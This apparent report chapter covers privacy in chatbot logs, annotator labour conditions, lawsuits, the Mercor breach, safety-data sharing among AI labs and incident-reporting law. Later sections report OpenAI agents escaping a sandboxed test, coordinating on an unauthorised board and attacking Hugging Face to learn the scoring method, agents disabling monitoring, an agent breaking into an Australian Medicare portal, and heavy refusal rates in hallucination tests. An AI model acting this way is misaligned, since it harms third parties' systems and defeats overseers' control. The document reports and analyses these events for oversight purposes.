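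To measure how accurately AI systems can identify interviewees, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The best systems named the right person in about 48% of them. Three open models did so in 15% to 28% from their training alone, without web search. The group included many journalists, filmmakers and founders with a public profile, so most people are harder to identify. Professors in the group were much easier to identify than actors, who share their film credits with large casts.

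The team then tested common protections on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 systems had solved. Presidio, software that masks names and similar details, lowered average accuracy from 75% to 62%, and at least one system still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. Zhao and colleagues had also used Presidio, with additional rules, to clean WildChat. Replacing identifying details with false ones lowered accuracy to 34% but made the data less truthful. An instruction not to identify anyone lowered it further, to 22%, but an attacker can leave that instruction out.

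These rates do not apply to chatbot logs. An interviewer asks people to describe their jobs, while many chatbot users reveal little about themselves. But a person who returns often may reveal much more across many conversations than in one interview, and WildChat's address codes make it easier to link those conversations.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about a person who can be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Deleting names or replacing addresses with codes does not necessarily exempt a conversation log from the GDPR. Cheap search agents make it harder for an organisation to argue that identification is unlikely.

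An organisation that collects or studies such logs needs a legal ground. WildChat relied on consent, which must be informed and freely given, and which users can withdraw. Companies that monitor their own services more often rely on legitimate interests. To do so, a company must have a lawful aim, such as preventing fraud, and show that it needs the data for that aim and that users' interests do not outweigh that aim. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that this ground can also cover AI development if a company meets these three conditions. Users can object, and the company must not keep identifiable data for longer than its purpose requires.

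Stricter rules apply to data on health, sex life, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. A legitimate interest is not enough to process such data, and the organisation also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent or research authorised by law with suitable safeguards. Conversations about self-harm or sex, which are especially useful for safety work, often fall under these rules. If a user describes a relative's illness, the user's consent does not cover the relative.

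A narrow exception in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, not share it with others, and delete it after correcting the bias. The exception would let a company check whether a recruitment system treats ethnic groups differently, but it does not generally permit searching conversations for misuse.

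In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and models as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Lawmakers changed the package before it took effect in July 2026, so an organisation that wants to rely on the wider permission should check the wording and conditions in the final text.

### The ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times* case

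A court order can also override a retention policy. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York, and they wanted logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, nor did it affect business customers with zero-retention agreements.

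OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved for the case. In November, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the dispute and proposed searching for relevant ones instead. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026, reasoning that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order gave users enough protection.

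These safeguards are stronger than those for a public dataset because the recipients are known and a court can punish them for misusing the data. But the users had not agreed to this use, and the re-identification studies suggest that removing names would not protect everyone if the logs leaked.

### How long to keep conversations

Keeping conversations longer helps a company investigate misuse that takes place over months or involves many accounts. The company can also go back to old conversations when it learns of a new kind of attack, or to check whether an apparent failure has happened before. If it deletes all conversations after 30 days, it can't use older ones for any of these purposes.

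The privacy risk grows with the number of conversations stored. If traffic is steady, a company that keeps every conversation for five years holds about 60 times as many as one that keeps them for 30 days. Any of them could leak, and a court could demand them all. The risk to each user can also rise after collection, because search tools improve and new public information appears. Li points out that a scientist interviewed while their paper was under review may become identifiable when the paper is published.

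Keeping only flagged conversations for longer is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on how well the classifier works. On ToxicChat, OpenAI's 2023 moderation tool caught only 12% of toxic prompts. A company using it this way would have deleted most toxic conversations, including those it needed to find out what the tool was missing. Keeping a small random sample of unflagged conversations for longer would help reveal these gaps, though it would also mean storing the words of people who had done nothing wrong. Storing only classifier scores and grouped summaries reveals less about users, but nobody can check whether a score was right once the text is deleted.

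## What is known about the people who label

Developers rarely say which companies supply their annotators, and annotators usually have to sign agreements not to discuss the work. Outsiders learn about annotators mostly from surveys, interviews and court papers. These sources seldom separate safety work from other labelling, because the same person may check facts on one project and try to provoke a chatbot on the next.

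### From developer to annotator

A developer usually pays a vendor to find and manage annotators. Silva's March 2026 study for the Dutch research group SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, identified at least 30 vendors that work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. The study draws on public sources such as press reports and company documents, not on the contracts themselves, so it is better evidence of which vendors work for which companies than of the terms of their contracts.

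Vendors that supply labellers can also hire them through other firms. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes the vendor GlobalLogic, which supplies people to rate Google's AI products. GlobalLogic employs some of these raters itself and hires others through at least seven staffing firms, so colleagues on one project can have different holidays and sick pay.

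Some vendors are outsourcing firms that mostly employ their annotators. Others run online platforms, such as Scale AI's Outlier, where annotators are independent contractors. The table shows how the two arrangements typically differ in the United States.

| | Employee | Contractor on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | By the hour | Often by the task, sometimes only if the client accepts the work |
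| Minimum wage and overtime | The law guarantees both | Neither, unless a court finds that the worker is really an employee |
| Losing the job | Dismissal or redundancy | The platform closes the account, sometimes without notice |

Annotators employed by vendors still lack job security, because many vendors depend on a few large clients. The vendor Appen got about 30% of its revenue from Google when Google ended their contract in 2024, and Appen then cut at least 100 jobs. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes how the outsourcing firm Sama made more than 1,000 people in Nairobi redundant in April 2026 after Meta ended its contract there. A developer that changes vendors also loses annotators who have learned its rules, so labels from before and after the change may not be comparable.

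### Surveys and interviews

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the US between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

| Working conditions | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Receive pay for time without tasks | 30% |
| Receive no pay for tests to qualify for work | 53% |
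| Receive no pay for training | 26% |
| Find the standards for keeping the job completely clear | 14% |
| Have no mental health support from the employer | 62% |

Contractors reported a median pay rate of $20.50, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees. However, 56% of contractors had unpaid training, compared with 10% of full-time employees.

The team tested the questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks. People with complaints have more reason to answer such a survey, so the results probably make conditions look worse than they are for the average worker. People who fear breaking a secrecy agreement may have stayed away, which could bias the results in the other direction. The workforce probably numbers tens of thousands, and nobody has a list of them to draw a random sample from.

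According to the report's summary, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they are not trained for, but the detailed answers add up to 83%. That total includes the 37% who said it happened "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. The finding that 73% had at some point earned less than the minimum wage is based on the 22 people who had worked out their real hourly pay, so it represents about 16 people.

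For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, two journalists contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50, mainly contractors for Outlier and its competitors. AlgorithmWatch does not explain how the journalists found these workers. Workers in five countries independently said that most training and meetings at Outlier were unpaid. This is good evidence that the practice exists, but it does not show how common it is across the industry. Outlier replied to the journalists without answering their specific questions.

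According to the interviews, Outlier gives its clients and projects code names, and one worker said the company forbids contractors even to discuss who the client might be. Annotators who do not know what a label is for will find it harder to judge cases the rules do not cover.

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany investigate their own workplaces. Colleagues may tell them things they would not tell a stranger, but the researchers have a stake in what they find.

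### Pay

Pay rates vary widely by country and skill. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, for the news agency AFP, October 2025) reports on workers from Kenya to Colombia. *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* (Cook) summarises an investigation by the magazine Rest of World. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) gives an average rate for Brazil.

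| Workers | Pay in US dollars | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the US, on Outlier | Up to 180 an hour | Advertised maximum (Cook) |
| Specialists such as biologists, on Outlier | 30 to 50 an hour | Listed rates (Rojas) |
| Tagalog speakers in the Philippines, on Outlier | Up to 7.50 an hour | Advertised maximum (Cook) |
| Data workers in Brazil | Less than 2 an hour | Average (Dias) |
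| An employee of Sama in Nairobi | About 230 a month before tax | One worker's account (Arends) |

The pay gap between the doctors and the Tagalog speakers reflects qualifications as well as location. An advertised maximum also doesn't show how much work is available. Mint's *An AI job boom?* presents early findings from a researcher who has interviewed ten workers in China and Australia. The best-paid specialist tasks were rare, and people doing general labelling typically earned 6 Australian dollars a day or less.

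Hourly rates overstate earnings when part of the work is unpaid. One British contractor told AlgorithmWatch that he had done about 36 hours of paid work for Outlier, at a starting rate of 15 dollars an hour, and 12 hours of unpaid training. Over all 48 hours, that comes to about 11.25 dollars an hour.

Anthropic told AFP that its vendors must pay annotators at least 16 dollars an hour. AFP did not report whether this minimum covers time spent training and waiting. If it doesn't, and a quarter of an annotator's time is unpaid, as in the British case, the minimum is effectively 12 dollars an hour.

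### Harm from disturbing material

In the US survey, 70% of workers said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could refuse such work or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they did not sign. A worker at the vendor Telus described watching videos of people dying and of cats being tortured, and said opting out might leave no tasks. Only 1% of respondents had a limit on how long they could spend on sensitive material.

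These answers show that many respondents see disturbing material with little support, but not how often it makes people ill. To measure that, researchers would need to follow annotators' health over time and compare it with that of colleagues on other tasks, because low pay and insecure work can also cause anxiety and depression.

Red-teaming may carry a different risk from viewing harmful content, because the tester has to think and write like an abuser. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues (2025) compare red-teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and suggest adapting the ways those professions protect their members. They base this suggestion on the parallels between the jobs, and did not measure red-teamers' health or test the safeguards.

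Researchers have tested some protections for people who review images. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease had crowdworkers use six versions of a moderation tool. Versions that blurred an image and let the worker reveal parts of it reduced the emotional impact without making decisions slower or less accurate. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) found that showing images in greyscale helped professional reviewers, who struggled when images were fully blurred. These experiments measured short-term feelings, not lasting illness. Neither method would help much with text, which an annotator has to read to label.

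The largest legal precedent comes from social media. Reuters' *Judge OKs $85 mln settlement of Facebook moderators' PTSD claims* reports that more than 10,000 moderators in four US states were to receive $1,000 to $50,000 each. Facebook also agreed to provide better review tools and coaching sessions with counsellors. It admitted no wrongdoing. Facebook had argued that each person's risk depended on factors such as genetics and life outside work, but the case settled before the judge could rule on that argument.

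### Working conditions and label quality

Many annotators believe their conditions lead to worse labels. In the US survey, 69% had an expected time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. One Telus worker said he might have five paid minutes to check a three-hour video. A GlobalLogic rater said managers told staff to ask Google's Gemini instead of doing their own research, which would pass the model's mistakes into the labels used to judge it.

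Payment rules can also distort red-teaming data. A former Outlier worker described having two hours to make a model misbehave and receiving no pay if it did not. Under that rule, workers have reason to repeat attacks that are known to work and avoid hard ones. The resulting data would contain too many familiar attacks and too few failed attacks. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* cites a researcher who learned from interviews that Outlier had offered bonuses of 100 to 200 dollars for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which allows about seven minutes per task with no breaks or sleep.

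Few experiments have tested how instructions and pay affect labelling, and the best known did not use safety labels. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen divided 307 annotators into six groups, which labelled images under different instructions and payments. Annotators with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with vague ones. Extra pay also improved accuracy, which was highest, at 87.5%, in the group with both clear rules and extra pay. But *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) found that paying crowdworkers more per task increased the number of tasks they did without improving the quality of their work.

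The crowdworkers who labelled the 2021 dialogue dataset were fairly well paid but often disagreed, so good pay is not enough by itself to ensure agreement. There was no lower-paid group for comparison, so they might have disagreed even more for less money.

The evidence that pay, time limits or distress change safety labels is therefore limited. A vendor could test time limits cheaply by giving the same prompts to two randomly chosen groups, one with five minutes per item and the other with fifteen, and comparing each group's labels with careful expert labels. It could test payment rules for red-teaming in the same way. Distress is harder to study because it would be wrong to upset people deliberately. However, a vendor could hide repeated items in the work and check whether annotators become less consistent after long periods on disturbing material.

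### The cases against Scale AI and Surge AI

In *Schuster v. Scale AI*, filed in a federal court in California in January 2025, six contractors allege that training models caused them psychological harm. They say they dealt daily with material on suicide, bestiality and violence against women and children, and never received the counselling they were promised, according to Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*. Some also say they had to hold hours-long conversations with a model about these subjects, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The contractors are suing for negligence and unfair competition. The harm they allege includes "moral injury", which can arise when people act against deeply held values.

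Scale AI disputes the suit. It told Inc. that this kind of training is critical to safe AI and that it does not take projects that may include child sexual abuse material. It later told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. AFP reported in October 2025 that the court cases against Scale AI were ongoing.

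A separate case, *McKinney v. Scale AI*, concerns wages. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the person works free of its control, does work outside its usual business and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. The second condition is hard for a labelling company to meet. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that Scale AI agreed to pay that sum to people who had worked for it in California between December 2020 and February 2026. A judge has preliminarily approved the settlement. Scale AI denies liability, and the settlement does not decide whether its contractors are legally employees. The US Department of Labor dropped its own investigation of the company in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF.

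Surge AI faces a similar claim. A proposed class action filed in a California state court in May 2025 accuses the company of deliberately treating employees as contractors to save on labour costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Surge AI's clients include Meta and OpenAI, according to the suit. Anthropic also works with the company. AFP reported in October 2025 that Surge AI was still facing legal action.

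Courts may never decide many such claims in public, because workers often agree in advance to private arbitration. A federal judge ordered a former moderator to arbitrate with Telus for that reason (Courthouse News, *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms*). In June 2026, a startup that supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked a Texas judge to send a misclassification claim to arbitration as well (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

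In October 2026, the privacy group noyb also asked regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria to fine Scale AI. It alleges that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's contractors and record their keystrokes and mouse movements. Scale AI says the claims are unfounded, that workers consent to its practices and that some projects use a recording tool that workers switch on themselves, according to the Straits Times article *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

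### Company standards and labour rules

Anthropic told AFP that, besides paying its minimum rate, vendors must follow rules on the wellbeing of people who handle sensitive content. OpenAI said it has strict rules on safety and fair pay and acts when a vendor breaks them. Google said it audits its vendors, but that GlobalLogic, as the employer, is responsible for its workers' conditions.

Outside checks are rare. Fairwork, a research project that grades online platforms, has assessed four of the 30 vendors on Silva's list, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen told SOMO that it has since introduced rates at or above local minimum wages, and Scale AI called parts of the assessment too subjective.

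Kenya has no law specifically on data annotation, and its Data Labelers Association, which has about 800 members, has pressed for contracts, breaks and psychological support. In the US, workers have won some improvements through the Alphabet Workers Union, including an agreement that bans keystroke-monitoring software for contractors who write help pages for Google through the vendor Accenture. But organising can be risky. GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay and conditions, and it declined to comment to AFP.

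The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, has been working on a convention on platform work, which was due to come before its annual conference in June 2026. The convention would bind only the countries that ratified it. Its effect on annotators would depend largely on whether those countries applied it to people who work online for clients abroad.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a startup valued at 10 billion dollars, recruits people to train models for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to the law firm Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), an attacker tampered with two versions of LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models, on 27 March 2026. This exposed thousands of companies, including Mercor, which confirmed the attack four days later. A criminal group then claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data.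 The firm, which was looking for clients, said the data might include contractors' profiles, their conversations with Mercor's AI systems, internal messages, source code and access keys.

Workers filed at least seven class actions within weeks of the Mercor data breach (Bindley, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, 2026). They allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Some of the claims concern what Mercor did with data before the breach, such as sharing screen recordings with clients and using interviews to train models. Mercor strongly disputes the claims and told the *Wall Street Journal* that it complies with the law and acted quickly to fix the problem (PYMNTS, *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, 2026).

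The breach may also have exposed the secret methods that leading developers use to train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

A vendor that serves several rival developers can hold labelling rules, prompts and examples of good answers from all of them. A leak of safety data could show attackers what a classifier's makers count as harmful, or reveal the questions in an unpublished test. Someone with stolen access keys could also change labels, which is harder to notice than theft. A developer can limit the damage by giving each vendor only the items it needs, keeping its final test questions elsewhere and checking returned files against its own copies.

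## What AI companies share with each other and with governments

AI developers deliberately share some safety data with rivals and governments. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's model, and an agent that escapes from one company's test can break into someone else's computers.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Rival developers exchange such data mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. In March 2025, all member companies signed an agreement to share information about the most capable AI models. The forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three categories of information.

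| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, models acting on their own |

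The agreement is meant for risks to national security and public safety. Much of the data described in earlier sections, such as labels on hate speech or medical advice, probably falls outside it. Sharing is also voluntary, so a company that finds a new jailbreak may keep it to itself. Members keep the information they share confidential among themselves.

Forum members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, detecting attacks and generating synthetic data to train a model against a known weakness. A shared jailbreak can therefore end up in training data at several companies, so an error in it can do more harm and records of where it came from are more useful.

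In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop test data on dual-use prompts, requests that could help either a defender or an attacker. It planned a pilot with companies outside the Forum, and in May it was still working to bring them in.

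The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but outsiders can't check this because it has not published how many jailbreaks members shared, who supplied them or how many models they affected. Its description would fit one large contribution from a single company as well as regular exchanges among all six. The Forum could publish how many shared jailbreaks worked on another member's model when that member received them, and how many still worked a month later. Outsiders could then see whether sharing leads to repairs, without seeing any of the prompts.

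### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event that meets set criteria | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
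| Between whom | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually from a company to an authority | The company's own teams and those affected |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Example | A developer sends a new jailbreak to its rivals | A developer notifies a regulator that an agent broke into a hospital's network | The developer stops the agent and the hospital closes the hole |

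The Forum argues that each activity needs its own rules, because companies would share less if telling a rival about a weakness also obliged them to report it to a regulator. It therefore wants mandatory reporting to cover clearly defined incidents, and companies to report near misses and minor events voluntarily. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when companies have to give a cause before they know it.

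The point about discouraging sharing is plausible, but the Forum's members would have to report, so they benefit from narrow reporting duties. The objection to short deadlines is weaker, because a law can require a brief notice within days and a full analysis later.

### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* described a more contentious use of the Forum, in which the three companies were exchanging information about adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. They call it adversarial when an outsider uses it to copy a model in breach of its terms of use.

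Copying a model this way takes a very large number of requests. If the copier spreads them over several companies, each company sees only part of the pattern, so sharing what they see could expose the copier sooner. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, and most of the other details come from unnamed sources.

The companies argue that copying is a safety risk because a copy may acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards, such as its refusal to help make a deadly pathogen. Most Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the models privately. But the companies also have a commercial motive, because copies can undercut their prices. According to one of the article's sources, US officials estimate that copying costs American developers billions of dollars a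 year in lost profit.

Detecting a copier serves both aims, so it is not clear from the exchange alone which matters more. The safety argument depends on whether copying gives the copier dangerous abilities it would otherwise lack, and on whether the copy is easier to misuse than the original. Researchers could test the second point by giving the same harmful requests to the original, the copy, and versions of the copy altered to remove its refusals. When the article appeared, the American companies had not published evidence of how far Chinese progress depended on distillation, and uncertainty about competition law was limiting what they shared.

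### Testing each other's models

Companies can also give rivals access to their models instead of sharing data. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published their findings that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with serious misuse, including attacks and biological weapons. On most of the tests, o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

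All these models are now old, and the results were never a fair ranking because each company designed its own tests and knew its own models better. The exercise did show that rivals can find faults in each other's models without sharing their private test prompts.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed making tests of each other's models a legal obligation. According to SBS News' *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean account of that report, lawyers were working in early 2026 to complete the agreement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes the talks as still under way in September, but the original headline and the Korean account both place them earlier. A person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies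 had reached a final agreement, and neither company is publicly known to have signed one. Both declined to comment.

Under the draft, each company would get access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. The promise would make it harder to use a safety test as cover for distillation, but it could also make the results harder to check. If a tester had to delete a model's answers, nobody could later relabel them under better rules or find out whether an AI labeller had misjudged them. The companies could avoid this by leaving the answers with the company that owns the model, or with a third party.

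The draft excluded unreleased models, according to UDN's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*. This is a serious gap because the most prominent incidents of 2026 occurred while OpenAI was testing or using models internally. Elon Musk has proposed that rival companies review each other's models before release, which would come closer to covering such incidents.

### A standards body and outside evaluators

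Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. If companies counted incidents in the same way, their reports would be much easier to compare.

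The Authority is modelled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but dropped the idea when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Nobody has explained how the Authority would punish a member that hid an incident. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, and there has been no public sign of a launch.

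OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on their task, the four firms may see unfinished models, source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems. Apollo, for example, will examine flagged behaviour and records of interventions to judge whether a model could secretly work against its developer, and whether OpenAI would notice.

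This is far more than companies give each other, but the public may see only part of it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought tight control over what evaluators publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not seek approval over full reports, and that evaluators can disclose any major removals. Even when evaluators disclose a removal, readers can't tell whether it was a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

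### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many safety datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day.

OpenAI gave records of the agents' activity to outside investigators. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published reports alongside OpenAI's own on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

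The records also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had concluded from its own investigation that the agents wanted the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR examined the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hiding the answers more securely would not stop agents that were looking for the scoring method. A victim can see which files an agent opened, but usually only the developer has records of the agent's reasoning.

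That account isn't always reliable, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behaviour. Investigators also depend on the developer for complete records. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI later reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Investigators should therefore compare a developer's logs with independent ones, such as the victim's, although OpenAI's finding doesn't show that anything was missing from the Hugging Face records.

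### The Medicare breach

A month before that attack, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, it found a way into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

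Emails and messages released by the Australian government show how slowly news of the breach spread. The table's dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time. The breach took place on 18 June in US time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
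| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the fault and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs, and then took at least 29 days to notify the agency. It emailed an address where members of the public report security problems, and nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency rated the incident's impact "low", which may help explain why the news took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office.

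The agency was also concerned about publicity, and its head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A short delay in publishing gives a victim time to fix the vulnerability before others exploit it. But it also leaves other organisations unaware that they should check their own systems, so any such agreement needs an end date.

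The Australian government ordered a rapid review and in November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider requiring companies to report AI incidents by fixed deadlines, including cyberattacks by agents and other behaviour the developer did not intend. The review also proposed a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

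### Who must report what

At the time of the OpenAI agent breach, Australia let AI companies decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report them. California, New York and the EU have already adopted one.

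| | Who reports | What | How fast | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred | The state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services |
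| EU, since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Australia, proposed | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined | Incidents, not yet defined | "Rapidly" | The Australian government |

The EU's law sets no fixed deadline for these providers to report incidents, but a voluntary code of practice does. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They then send updates and a final report. Reporting in stages largely answers the Forum's objection that a company can't explain an incident within days. Separate EU rules cover high-risk systems,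 such as recruitment software, whose providers report to national authorities.

The definition of an incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts if this makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and the law would probably not have required a company to report it.

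If the incident had qualified, New York's 72-hour deadline, counted from 12 August, would have ended on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August, both well before OpenAI's email. But neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because a company has to report only what it has discovered. To shorten that period, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents or review their records regularly.

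Other US states are taking different approaches. According to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Bills in Congress would introduce national incident reporting, but none has become law.

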